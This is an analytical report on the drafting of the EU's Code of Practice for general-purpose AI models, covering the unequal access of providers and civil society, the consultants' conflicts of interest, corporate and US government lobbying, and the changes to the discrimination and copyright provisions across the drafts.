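| Dedicated workshops with the chairs | Before the first draft and in later rounds | One, for civil society, after the third draft |
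| Bilateral meetings | On request | On request |

Public authorities had their own meetings. The European Commission's timeline, for example, lists a progress briefing for the AI Board on 10 December 2024 and a session between the chairs and the European Parliament the next day.

### The April 2025 investigation

Much of what is publicly known about the meetings comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, and LobbyControl, a similar organisation in Germany. The two groups published it on 30 April 2025, between the third draft and the final text. They interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and analysed lobbying papers, several confidential, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta.

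According to the two groups, more than 1,000 stakeholders applied to take part and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, about 350 of which had no access to the provider workshops. The groups also cite a reported list of companies invited to the workshops. Fifteen American firms made up nearly half the list, so it must have had a little over thirty names. It included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with European developers such as Mistral AI and the Finnish company SiloAI. The list doesn't show which of the invited companies attended or spoke.

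An obvious weakness of the investigation is that nearly everyone it quotes on how the meetings worked came from one side of the dispute. The named participants worked for civil society groups, think tanks or writers' organisations. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that two of the council's officers gave interviews, and the council was lobbying hard for changes to the Code at the time. The investigation quotes none of the chairs, who were bound by confidentiality, and no company employee describing a workshop. The Commission and the AI Office did not answer the groups' questions before publication.

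Its basic description of the meetings is still credible. The Commission announced the provider workshops, and Alexander Peukert, the copyright co-chair, agrees that few of the other participants got to speak in the plenaries, though he thinks the workshops were justified.

### What happened in the provider workshops

The European Commission announced the first provider workshop in the autumn of 2024, before the chairs had published anything. Discussion would follow the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. To make up for meeting in private, the AI Office promised to share "high-level meeting minutes" with everyone in the Plenary. Sources told the campaign groups that the other participants never received them.

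In December 2025 an academic researcher used the EU's rules on public access to ask the Commission for documents about the drafting. The correspondence indicates that the Commission had a list of all participants and minutes of about five workshops. It asked the researcher to cut the request to 15 documents, and later sent several batches of files. Circulating a few sets of minutes during the drafting would have taken little work and let the other participants answer the providers' arguments.

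The timing of the first workshop also favoured the providers. The chairs based their first draft on the written consultation and a provider workshop, according to the European Commission. The working groups met from 18 to 21 November and the Plenary on 22 November, a week after the draft came out. So apart from the opening meeting in September, providers were the only private participants with a scheduled chance to talk to the chairs before there was a draft. This early access may have mattered more than a later meeting, because the chairs were still deciding how to organise the Code, and in later rounds they mostly filled in and revised what they had written.

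### What happened in a plenary

Ordinary participants had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online tool for audience questions and polls, where other participants could vote for them. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the AI Office normally took the top ten, although the group's sources said that "controversial questions would sometimes be side-stepped".

Participants could not unmute themselves during the call. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said there was also no chat, and that people could respond to a speaker only with emojis. Some participants did speak, since they could apply for a slot beforehand, but the deadline sometimes passed before the AI Office had sent out the document to be discussed.

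Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, so ten questions would have been about one for every hundred people. Peukert counts only four plenaries in the whole process. Some restriction was unavoidable, because a call on which hundreds of people could unmute themselves would have been useless to participants and chairs.

Participants had no list of who else was taking part, which is harder to explain. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list and did not get one. She told the campaign groups that she wrote down every name she saw on the screen and looked the people up afterwards to find possible allies. Members of the European Parliament had asked the AI Office for a list as early as October 2024. Privacy could be a reason to withhold individuals' names, but hardly those of companies and associations.

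The missing list also made the voting on questions less fair. Voting favours people who can organise support, and the large technology companies already knew each other and shared trade associations. A writers' group and a children's rights group might have had the same question without knowing they were both on the call.

Written comments were, in principle, the most equal channel because every participant had the same deadline. But a company with a large policy team could put several people on a new draft, while many civil society groups had only one or two people following the entire process. The third draft was especially difficult for them because it arrived weeks late and, according to the campaign groups, without notice.

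In a joint letter that March, EWC, CEATL and EFJ (2025), which represent European writers, literary translators and journalists, complained of an "increasingly hectic and still non-transparent consultation process". They also objected that the third draft continued to ignore their feedback. That second objection does not necessarily point to a problem with the process, since the chairs may have read the comments carefully and disagreed with them.

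### The late workshop and a walkout

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. When the third draft came out in March 2025, the European Commission (2025) offered further workshops to providers and member states' representatives, and said the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations as well. The workshop for civil society was the only one of its kind in the process. Van der Geest said the organisers told attendees that "there would only be minor changes possible".

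If that is accurate, the workshop came too late to be of much use, because providers had already been meeting the chairs for about half a year. The AI Office could have held the first civil society workshop in October 2024, alongside the first one for providers. This would have taken perhaps an extra afternoon of the chairs' time.

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process on 2 April 2025, three days after the deadline for comments on the third draft. According to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*, the group said it left because the draft did not protect the right to information and because technology companies had "overwhelming influence" over the drafting. The first reason concerns the Code's content, so the departure was only partly a protest about access.

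Other groups considered leaving but stayed. One representative, speaking anonymously to the campaign groups, said that taking part let the authorities "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum protections might be weakened further if nobody was there to defend them. Reporters Without Borders had already had three chances to comment in writing, so it gave up less by leaving in April than it would have in the autumn. Its departure also drew more attention to deepfakes and disinformation than another submission would have.

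### Whether providers should have had more access

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Corporate Europe Observatory calls this a superficial reading. Google was right that providers were outnumbered, since they made up less than a tenth of the approved organisations. But the chairs did not base what they wrote on how many participants held each view. Being outnumbered mattered mainly on Slido, where votes determined which questions came up, and providers could also ask theirs elsewhere.

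The Commission's public reply is less convincing. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that everyone had been able to take part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements of workshops only for providers. The Commission could have defended this difference in treatment instead of denying it.

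Peukert has since made that defence, pointing out that Article 56(3) gives providers a stronger role in drawing up a code than civil society or academics, who may only support the work. Providers are also the only companies bound by the duties and the only ones that can sign the code. He argues that they know best how the technology works and what its limits are, and that a rule engineers could not implement would be a poor one even if every other participant liked it. He adds that the chairs were free to hold bilateral meetings with anyone who asked.

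This is a good case for having provider workshops. The argument from the Act's wording is the weakest part, because the same article gives independent experts only a supporting role, yet they wrote the whole code. The practical reasons are stronger, but they don't explain why other participants didn't get the promised minutes, or why civil society had to wait until the spring for its workshop. Bilateral meetings could have made up for some of this if every group had known it could ask for one, but there is no public list of which groups asked.

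Some people in civil society also saw merit in the arrangement. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaign groups that it "could be seen as a compromise", since the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the London institute Chatham House, praises the process as transparent and inclusive, but notes that some participants found it too fast and too technical to follow. Chatham House also proposed that the AI Office and the chairs publish a report on which meetings should be open and which closed.

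### How far access explains influence

The most serious allegation about access came in the last weeks of drafting. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had held bilateral meetings and received "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz had retired that year from a senior post at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit. Both were well placed to hear of this, but their article is an opinion piece that does not name the companies or cite a source.

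If they are right, this was a much bigger advantage than a seat at a workshop. The other participants saw no new text between the third draft and the final Code, so they could not have argued against a change they didn't know about. The human-rights group WITNESS also objects, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, to a "closed-doors process conducted with industry" during the drafting. That could refer to the same events or just to the provider workshops, so it adds little confirmation.

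Peukert, an insider, offers some indirect support. He argues that the published text must already have reflected the "positions and red lines" of the main parties, because otherwise companies could not have signed it and the authorities could not have approved it within three weeks. The chairs evidently knew what the providers would refuse to accept. But they could have learned this without secret meetings, because companies were also saying it in written comments, workshops and the press. Meta, for example, had announced in February 2025 that it would not sign.

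The campaign groups' own documents also make it hard to attribute much of the companies' influence to the workshops. Google and Microsoft had sent member states the confidential papers that the groups obtained. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, sent a paper to a Swedish ministry, and Google complained to the Commission about being outnumbered. All three could have lobbied in the same way without the provider workshops. The groups show that some changes in the third draft matched companies' requests. Successful lobbying could explain this, but the chairs could have made the same changes for other reasons, such as legal advice from the AI Office.

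A better test would compare the written submissions and workshop minutes with each draft. That would show which requests the chairs took up, whether each came from one company or many participants, and whether it first appeared in a closed meeting. The Commission holds hundreds of the submissions. Until somebody does that work, it is fair to conclude that providers had clearly better access, and that nobody has measured what they gained.

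### The consultants who handled the comments

Others also handled the comments before they reached the chairs. The AI Office had only about 140 staff in the spring of 2025, according to Eunews, and had hired three organisations to support the drafting: Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian consultancy; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

Insiders told the campaign groups that the consultants dealt with participants, handled external communications and collected questions and comments before meetings. They also reviewed or summarised written submissions for use in the drafting. Summarising was sensitive work because it meant choosing which points to include, and the chairs had so little time between drafts that they may well have known some submissions mainly through a summary.

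All three organisations had commercial ties to companies that the Code would cover. Corporate Europe Observatory lists the following:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Wavestone also worked with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses.
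- Accenture, a large consultancy that bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a "key partner" of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year. Membership gave them access to its task forces and "input on CEPS research priorities".

Earlier reports said that Wavestone had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients. This may be literally true, since its customers in the Copilot work were the French companies adopting it, but Wavestone still had a commercial reason to want Microsoft's products to sell well. It also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and a consultancy that sells compliance advice can profit from demanding rules, so its interests did not all favour a weak Code.

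Under the EU's Financial Regulation, the Commission should reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to do the work impartially. The Commission had asked bidders for this contract to state whether they had a conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, told the campaign groups that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict. He thought they could still be a political problem, and wanted to know whether the three had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone would not discuss its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, although the customer in this case was a public authority. Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

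Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the Commission also left the groups' follow-up questions unanswered. In June the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot cancel a contract. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that the groups argued the Commission should have rejected Wavestone and Intellera because they had a direct commercial interest in the rules.

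The complaint relied on a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned against giving policy work to firms with a stake in the market concerned. This was almost certainly the BlackRock case, in which the Commission had hired the asset manager to study how banking supervision should take account of environmental and social risks. Fontana reported in *Commission should have been more vigilant in the BlackRock case* that the Ombudsman criticised the Commission's lack of vigilance. But BlackRock advised on the policy itself, while the consultants on the Code, as far as is known, organised meetings and summarised comments. Nobody has pointed to a summary that misrepresented a submission.

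The Ombudsman has published no decision on the consultants. According to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, she had three inquiries open on AI in the EU administration in spring 2026, none about the contract. One was about possible gaps between the AI Act and a related code, including on reporting energy use.

Another of the three came from a separate complaint by the same Brussels campaign group, about technical standards for high-risk AI. In the letter opening that inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission about the unpublished names of the people writing the standards, the interests they represented and the minutes of their meetings. The inquiry led to a request for greater transparency, which she announced on 27 November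 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). That request covers the standards bodies but not the Code's consultants, participant list or workshop minutes.

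## Pressure from companies, governments and campaigners in 2025

A voluntary code fails if the companies it is meant for don't sign it, so the large providers could put pressure on the chairs and the Commission by threatening to refuse. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". The representative expected the authorities to refuse the companies some things but give them "enough to get them to sign".

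The Act gave the Commission legal leverage, because it would bind the companies whether or not they signed the Code, and the Commission could impose common rules if the Code failed. But the Commission would have had to impose those rules mainly on American companies while the US government was threatening Europe with tariffs.

Nemitz and Oueslati thought that the EU had weakened its own bargaining position. They wrote that some people in the EU had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success" because they wanted to look friendly to innovation and calm relations with Washington. Once officials measure success by signatures, a company can ask for something in return for signing. Threatening not to sign works best for a company that might still sign, since one that has ruled it out can't offer its signature in exchange.

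### February: Meta, Google and the US vice-president

The first pressure came from Meta. On 4 February 2025, while the chairs were working on the third draft, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025). He also complained of "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source models, the kind Meta was then releasing. Accounts differ on whether Meta had ruled out signing. Nemitz and Oueslati write that it announced it would not sign, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory reports that it would not sign without significant changes, which would make its stance a bargaining position more than a political statement.

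Nover reported in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* that Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the Code a "step in the wrong direction". Google also cast doubt on whether it would take part. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* that "a number of" large providers had said they would not sign the second draft.

The companies were also lobbying in private. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Google and Microsoft sent papers to member states arguing that the requirements went beyond the scope of the AI Act. This argument was shrewd because the chairs had promised to stay within the Act. They could weigh a complaint about cost against a rule's benefits, but a good argument that the rule fell outside the Act left them little choice.

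On 11 February, US Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that it would be a "terrible mistake" for European countries to get tougher with American technology companies. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the speech as background to the dispute over the Code. Also in February, President Trump signed an order threatening tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies.

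At the same summit, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", a week after Meta and Google had complained. Her department included the AI Office, which was advising the chairs on the law, though she did not write the Code herself. Companies that had just threatened to stay out could reasonably take her promise as encouragement.

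### March: the letters from legislators and civil society

The chairs published the third draft on 11 March. The list of risks that every provider of the most advanced models had to assess was shorter, and large-scale discrimination was no longer on it. The second draft had already put risks to privacy and from child sexual abuse material in a weaker category, which the chairs now described as being for "potential consideration".

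The most authoritative protest came on 25 March from eight people who had negotiated the AI Act. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, led by Brando Benifei, and the eighth was Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states' governments in the final talks. Voss, Hahn and van Sparrentak, the three MEPs who had questioned how the Commission was choosing the chairs, also signed. In their letter to Virkkunen, they called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and said the negotiators had never meant to make addressing these risks voluntary. They asked her to reject the Code if necessary. The Code needed official approval as well as companies' signatures, so this was the counterpart of the companies' threat not to sign.

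Benifei told Meyer that he and other negotiators had met the AI Office's experts the same day and that he saw "space for improvement". He thought there was pressure from the United States but that it would be "very naive" to expect that concessions would satisfy the Trump administration. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP who chaired the working group on governance, was one of the few chairs to respond in public. She acknowledged the letter's strong wording on the scope of the law and its suggestions for the text, and said the chairs looked forward to talking to everyone involved as they wrote the final version.

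A few days later, about fifteen organisations and individuals sent Virkkunen their own letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and The Future Society, where Oueslati worked. They feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". They also noted that, under the third draft, outside assessors would look only at risks the provider had selected, so a provider that left discrimination off its list would also keep it out of the external review.

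The campaigners coordinated much as the companies did, but openly and under their own names. Their letter cited the legislators' letter, and *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) cited both. Laura Caroli had worked for Benifei for ten years, including on the AI Act, and Laura Lazaro Cabrera worked for the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group that signed the civil society letter.

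### April to July: Washington, European industry and closed talks

The US government's mission to the EU then wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code in its current form. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported the letter on 26 April, and the Commission confirmed receiving it. MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* described the letter as a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, in which the mission asked the EU to pause the AI Act or at least fix the flaws in the Code. The mission called the Code "excessively burdensome" and repeated the companies' argument that parts of it had no basis in the Act.

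The Commission publicly resisted the pressure, judging by the Agence Europe headline *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. But the Code missed its 2 May deadline. Consultation with participants had ended in March, so the delay mostly gave more time to those who could still reach the chairs or the Commission privately.

Nemitz and Oueslati believed that American companies were refusing to sign the Code partly to show support for their government. But an AI Office official told Kroet in early May that the companies' attitude to the Code did not seem to have changed since the new administration took office (*US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, 2025). The official had an interest in sounding calm, but most of the large American providers eventually signed, which fits the official's account better.

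The closed talks came at the end. Nemitz and Oueslati reported that a few American companies had seen the latest text, and presented the Commission as granting access and coming under pressure. If so, the companies were bypassing the chairs and going to the institution that would decide whether to approve the chairs' work. The article doesn't identify a passage that changed as a result, so it is evidence that the companies had an opportunity to influence the text, but not that they won a concession.

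European companies also objected, mostly to the Act's timetable. According to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*, 44 large businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and Airbus, wrote to the Commission in early July asking it to "Stop the Clock", and Meta's Kaplan later cited their letter. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that some European AI developers, including Mistral, wanted a two-year delay, which the Commission refused. The 44 companies' letter came too close to the code's publication to have changed the text much, but it helped Meta answer the charge that only American companies objected.

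Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that on 18 July, eight days after the Code came out, Kaplan said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and confirmed that Meta would not sign. Either any concessions the chairs had made since February were not enough for Meta, or Meta had never intended to sign.

### How discrimination moved through the drafts

The campaigners' letters and the companies' papers covered many provisions. The one on large-scale illegal discrimination is the best to follow, because the companies' request is on record and the wording then changed twice.

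| Version | Where discrimination stood | What a provider had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six listed systemic risks | Consider it as a systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five selected systemic risks | Treat it as a systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | An example among other risks for "potential consideration" | Select it only if it met two conditions |
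| Final Code, July 2025 | An example of a risk to fundamental rights | Draw on it when listing possible risks, then decide whether it was systemic |

The second draft, published by the European Commission, was the strictest. Signatories would commit to treating a list of risks as systemic, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The chairs gave the example of models used in high-stakes automated decisions, which could illegally discriminate against large numbers of people. They excluded deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression.

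Google and Microsoft used identical words in their papers to ask for this risk to become optional. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two competitors coordinated their positions on small details of the Code. That is very likely, although a trade association could also have given both companies the wording.

The third draft, which the European Commission published in March, listed "risk to non-discrimination" as one example in an appendix. A provider had to select it only if "it can be reasonably foreseen" that the model would pose such a risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The legislators called this "entirely voluntary", which slightly overstated the provider's freedom, because the draft used "shall" for any risk that met both conditions. But they had some basis for the description, because the provider would judge whether the conditions were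 met, and the chairs' own note referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess".

The second draft's manipulation entry covered large-scale manipulation "with risks to fundamental rights or democratic values" and gave election interference as an example. The third draft focused the entry on distorting people's behaviour so that they make harmful decisions, and moved risks to democratic processes to the optional appendix, alongside discrimination.

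The final text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* partly reversed this. Four risks remain mandatory for every provider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Each provider must also list other risks that its model could pose. The examples that signatories "will draw upon" for this list include "non-discrimination", privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. Signatories then analyse each risk and decide which are systemic.

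A provider might discover that its model marks down older applicants when ranking job applications. The second draft would have required it to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination regardless of its own view. The third would have let it decide at the outset that the risk was not specific to advanced capabilities and assess it no further. The final Code requires the provider to consider the risk first, but the provider may still conclude that it isn't systemic, because one of the three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk is now that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider must keep a record of its key decisions, which the AI Office can ask to see.

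The restoration therefore gave campaigners a requirement that providers look for these risks, but not that they act on them. For each of the four mandatory risks, a provider must also define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that its model has not reached. For discrimination, it may use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. The final text did add some material that was in no earlier draft, such as listing "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" as a possible source of risk. Providers must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel, so either body could press a company to look harder at bias.

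### Whether the Act required discrimination to be on the list

The chairs gave a legal reason for the March change. They said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, the wording that opens the Act's definition of systemic risk. They wrote that the risks they had removed were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as EU law on data protection and online platforms.

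This argument has some merit. Much simpler software than a frontier model can discriminate against job applicants, so it is hard to call discrimination specific to the most advanced models. The second draft had also described discrimination as a risk from "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies, whereas the definition refers to capabilities. But the chairs had used the same definition in December when they put discrimination on the list, and had named specificity to high-impact capabilities as one of the considerations behind their choice.

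The negotiators argued that the chairs had confused which models the rules cover with which risks the providers of those models must assess. In their view, the provider of any covered model has to assess all serious risks to fundamental rights. The weakness of this argument is that in their letter they quote other parts of the definition but leave out the requirement the chairs relied on, that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

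Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues had a better argument, based on the Commission's power to designate a model as carrying systemic risk because of its reach, such as its number of users, even if its training used less computation than the threshold. They gave R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a possible example. If only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities count, the provider of a model designated for its reach might have very little to assess, and it is hard to see why lawmakers would have wanted that. They also pointed to Recital 110, which explains systemic risk and mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

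Whether bias is specific to advanced models is partly an empirical question. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research finding that larger models understood an American dialect better but were still prejudiced against its speakers. If prejudice is harder to detect in larger models, as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues suggest, this kind of discrimination might meet the chairs' own test.

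No court has decided between the chairs' reading, which follows the wording of the definition more closely, and the critics' reading, which fits the rest of the Act better. The chairs' other reason, that different laws would deal with discrimination, is weaker now because the Digital Omnibus has delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover recruitment. The chairs could not have known about the delay in March 2025.

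### What lobbying can be shown to have changed

Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to become an optional risk, and in the next draft it did. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that they "got their way", which is true of the outcome. Showing that the lobbying caused the change would require evidence that the chairs had seen the request and would otherwise have kept the risk on the list. The leaked papers had gone to member states. The companies probably made the same point to the chairs in their comments on the second draft, but nobody has published those comments.

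The chairs may have had other reasons for the change, including the definition itself. The AI Office, which was also their legal adviser, had already questioned in December whether a voluntary code was the right place for a list of systemic risks. A lobbyist can also cause a change by being right about the law, and it would be odd to call such a change a surrender.

One piece of evidence does point to industry influence, though more through companies' existing practices than their threats. The civil society letter quotes an explainer that the safety chairs published with the third draft, which aimed to make compliance "as easy as possible" with a framework that "many companies are already using". Its signatories objected that only one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer meaningfully addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. If the chairs modelled their list on the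 companies' existing frameworks, it would have closely resembled the companies' own even without pressure from Google or Microsoft.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that someone at the 24 March workshop for civil society described a need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The meeting's confidentiality rule kept them from naming the speaker. They seem to mean one of the drafters, though they don't say so explicitly. Even then, one person's remark would only hint at why thirteen people changed a text.

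American government pressure is easier to date. The mission's letter seems to have followed the third draft, by which time discrimination had already moved to the appendix, so the letter can't have caused that move. Vance's speech and the tariff order came early enough to affect this provision, but there is no public evidence that either did. The rules on fundamental rights became stricter between the letter and the final Code, which one would not expect if the US government had been dictating them.

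Timing alone does not prove that the campaigners influenced the Code either. The legislators and civil society groups protested in March, and the final Code restored part of what they had asked for. That timing is as much evidence of their influence as the timing of the first change is of Google's and Microsoft's. The case for the campaigners is slightly stronger, because Benifei discussed the problem with the AI Office and publicly predicted an improvement before it happened.

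Campaigners didn't always succeed. CDT (2024) had asked the chairs in December to drop both "large-scale" and "illegal" from the description of discrimination. It argued that "large-scale" could push small minorities down the list of priorities and that nobody yet knew how discrimination law applied to these models. The second draft kept both words. Companies did not all want the same thing. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models and was on the list for the provider workshops, wrote in its *EU AI Act* that it had objected to the selected risks since the first draft and wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate concerns.

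Both sides found something to like in the final Code. Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's working group on the Act, accepted that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting but thought the Code still struck a balance, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025). Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the starting point. It still had complaints about copyright, slower approvals and trade secrets, but did not mention the list of risks.

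In their statement of 10 July, included in the web edition of the European Commission's chapter, the nine safety chairs suggested that the Commission issue enforcement priorities making clear that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The text was final by then, so they could no longer change it to win signatures, which suggests that they sincerely held this narrow reading. Their suggestion also gives campaigners reason to worry, because following it would make it easier for a provider to consider discrimination and then set it aside.

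A chair accused of giving in to Google cannot describe the legal advice or the arguments that led to the change, because the chairs' confidentiality declaration lasts until July 2030 unless the AI Office releases them. But Google and Microsoft could publish their comments on the drafts, as CDT and Hugging Face did.

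## How two law professors drafted the copyright chapter

Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, the only lawyers among the thirteen chairs, wrote the Code's copyright chapter. The six-page chapter contains five of the Code's 40 measures, according to *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). BusinessEurope still called copyright the "make or break" chapter in its paper to the Swedish ministry, because it affected how companies collect training data. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance on other subjects was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

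### The duty they had to spell out

The copyright policy that Article 53 requires must in particular respect opt-outs from text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to generate information such as patterns and trends. Training a model normally involves copying works, which normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including commercial companies, to copy works for mining without permission on two main conditions. The work must be lawfully accessible, and the rightsholder must not have opted out by reserving the right to mine it "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. If the rightsholder has opted out, a company needs a licence to mine the work.

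Peukert (2026) described three layers of rules in *Copyright vs. AI in the European Union*, a talk given in Tokyo. Copyright law forbids using a work without permission unless an exception applies, the AI Act requires a policy for obeying copyright law, and the Code describes what that policy should contain. A company can therefore keep every promise in the Code and still lose a copyright case. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote in their first recital that following the Code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights".

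The two professors could specify the contents of a policy, but they could not widen or narrow the mining exception to help either side. Only EU lawmakers can change the exception, and the Court of Justice is the final authority on what it means.

### Four versions compared

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access | Ensure it | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure it | When crawling, do not get round paywalls and similar barriers | Much the same as the third draft |
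| Opt-outs | Obey robots.txt; best efforts on other signals | Much the same | Much the same, plus later versions of robots.txt | Obey robots.txt and any other signal that meets set conditions |
| Pirate sites | Reasonable measures to exclude them | Reasonable and proportionate measures against widely known sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude sites recognised by courts or authorities | Exclude sites recognised by courts or authorities |
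| Third-party datasets | Reasonable checks before signing a contract | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to obtain and test assurances | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the collector obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
| Infringing outputs | Reasonable measures, reaching companies that build on the model | Best efforts against overfitting; ban infringing uses | Reasonable efforts against memorisation; ban infringing uses | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards; ban infringing uses |
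| Complaints | Encouraged | Accept complaints about the use of specific works | Accept complaints about breaches of the Code | Accept these and act on them diligently |

The drafts only partly support Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that, between the second draft and the third, obligations became encouragements and firm promises became "reasonable efforts". The second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, already asked only for reasonable efforts or measures on datasets, lawful access and pirate sites. The third draft also kept the ban on infringing uses, which the group said had turned into reasonable efforts to limit infringing output. The "reasonable efforts" actually replaced a promise to make "best efforts" against overfitting (when a model learns its training examples so closely that it can reproduce them).

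The second draft replaced the first draft's commitment to ensure lawful access with a commitment to try to ensure it, the clearest change from a duty to an effort. By July 2025, the text no longer included "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts". The final chapter commits signatories to less than the second draft did, but with fewer qualifications.

The drafters turned some duties into encouragements. In the first draft, a company that also ran a search engine had to make sure that blocking its AI crawler would not make a site harder to find in search results. From the second draft on, the drafters only encouraged this. A newspaper that depends on Google for readers may not opt out if it fears losing them, so the change weakened the opt-out for some of the publishers most likely to use it. The third draft also made it optional for a company to publish a summary of its copyright policy, which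 had been a commitment in the second.

### Lawful access and pirate sites

Critics objected to the second draft's rule on lawful access for opposite reasons. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, had a speaking slot at the working group's meeting and described the dispute in *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Rightsholders thought that "reasonable and proportionate efforts" would lower their protection, because the directive requires lawful access without mentioning effort. Others thought the rule would shrink the exception, because a company would have to make sure in advance that its access was lawful instead of just avoiding illegal means. Google and Microsoft argued in their lobbying papers that this rule and the dataset checks would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law".

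The companies' argument is legally weak, because a voluntary code cannot change the burden of proof in a national court. However, the second draft asked them to document their efforts, and those records could help someone who sued them. The rightsholders' fear was exaggerated for a similar reason, because a judge would apply the directive, not the Code's softer wording. They still had cause to worry about the AI Office, which would judge companies by the Code. COMMUNIA had the best argument. Only the Court of Justice can define "lawfully accessible", a term of EU copyright law, so the drafters should not have attached a standard of effort to it.

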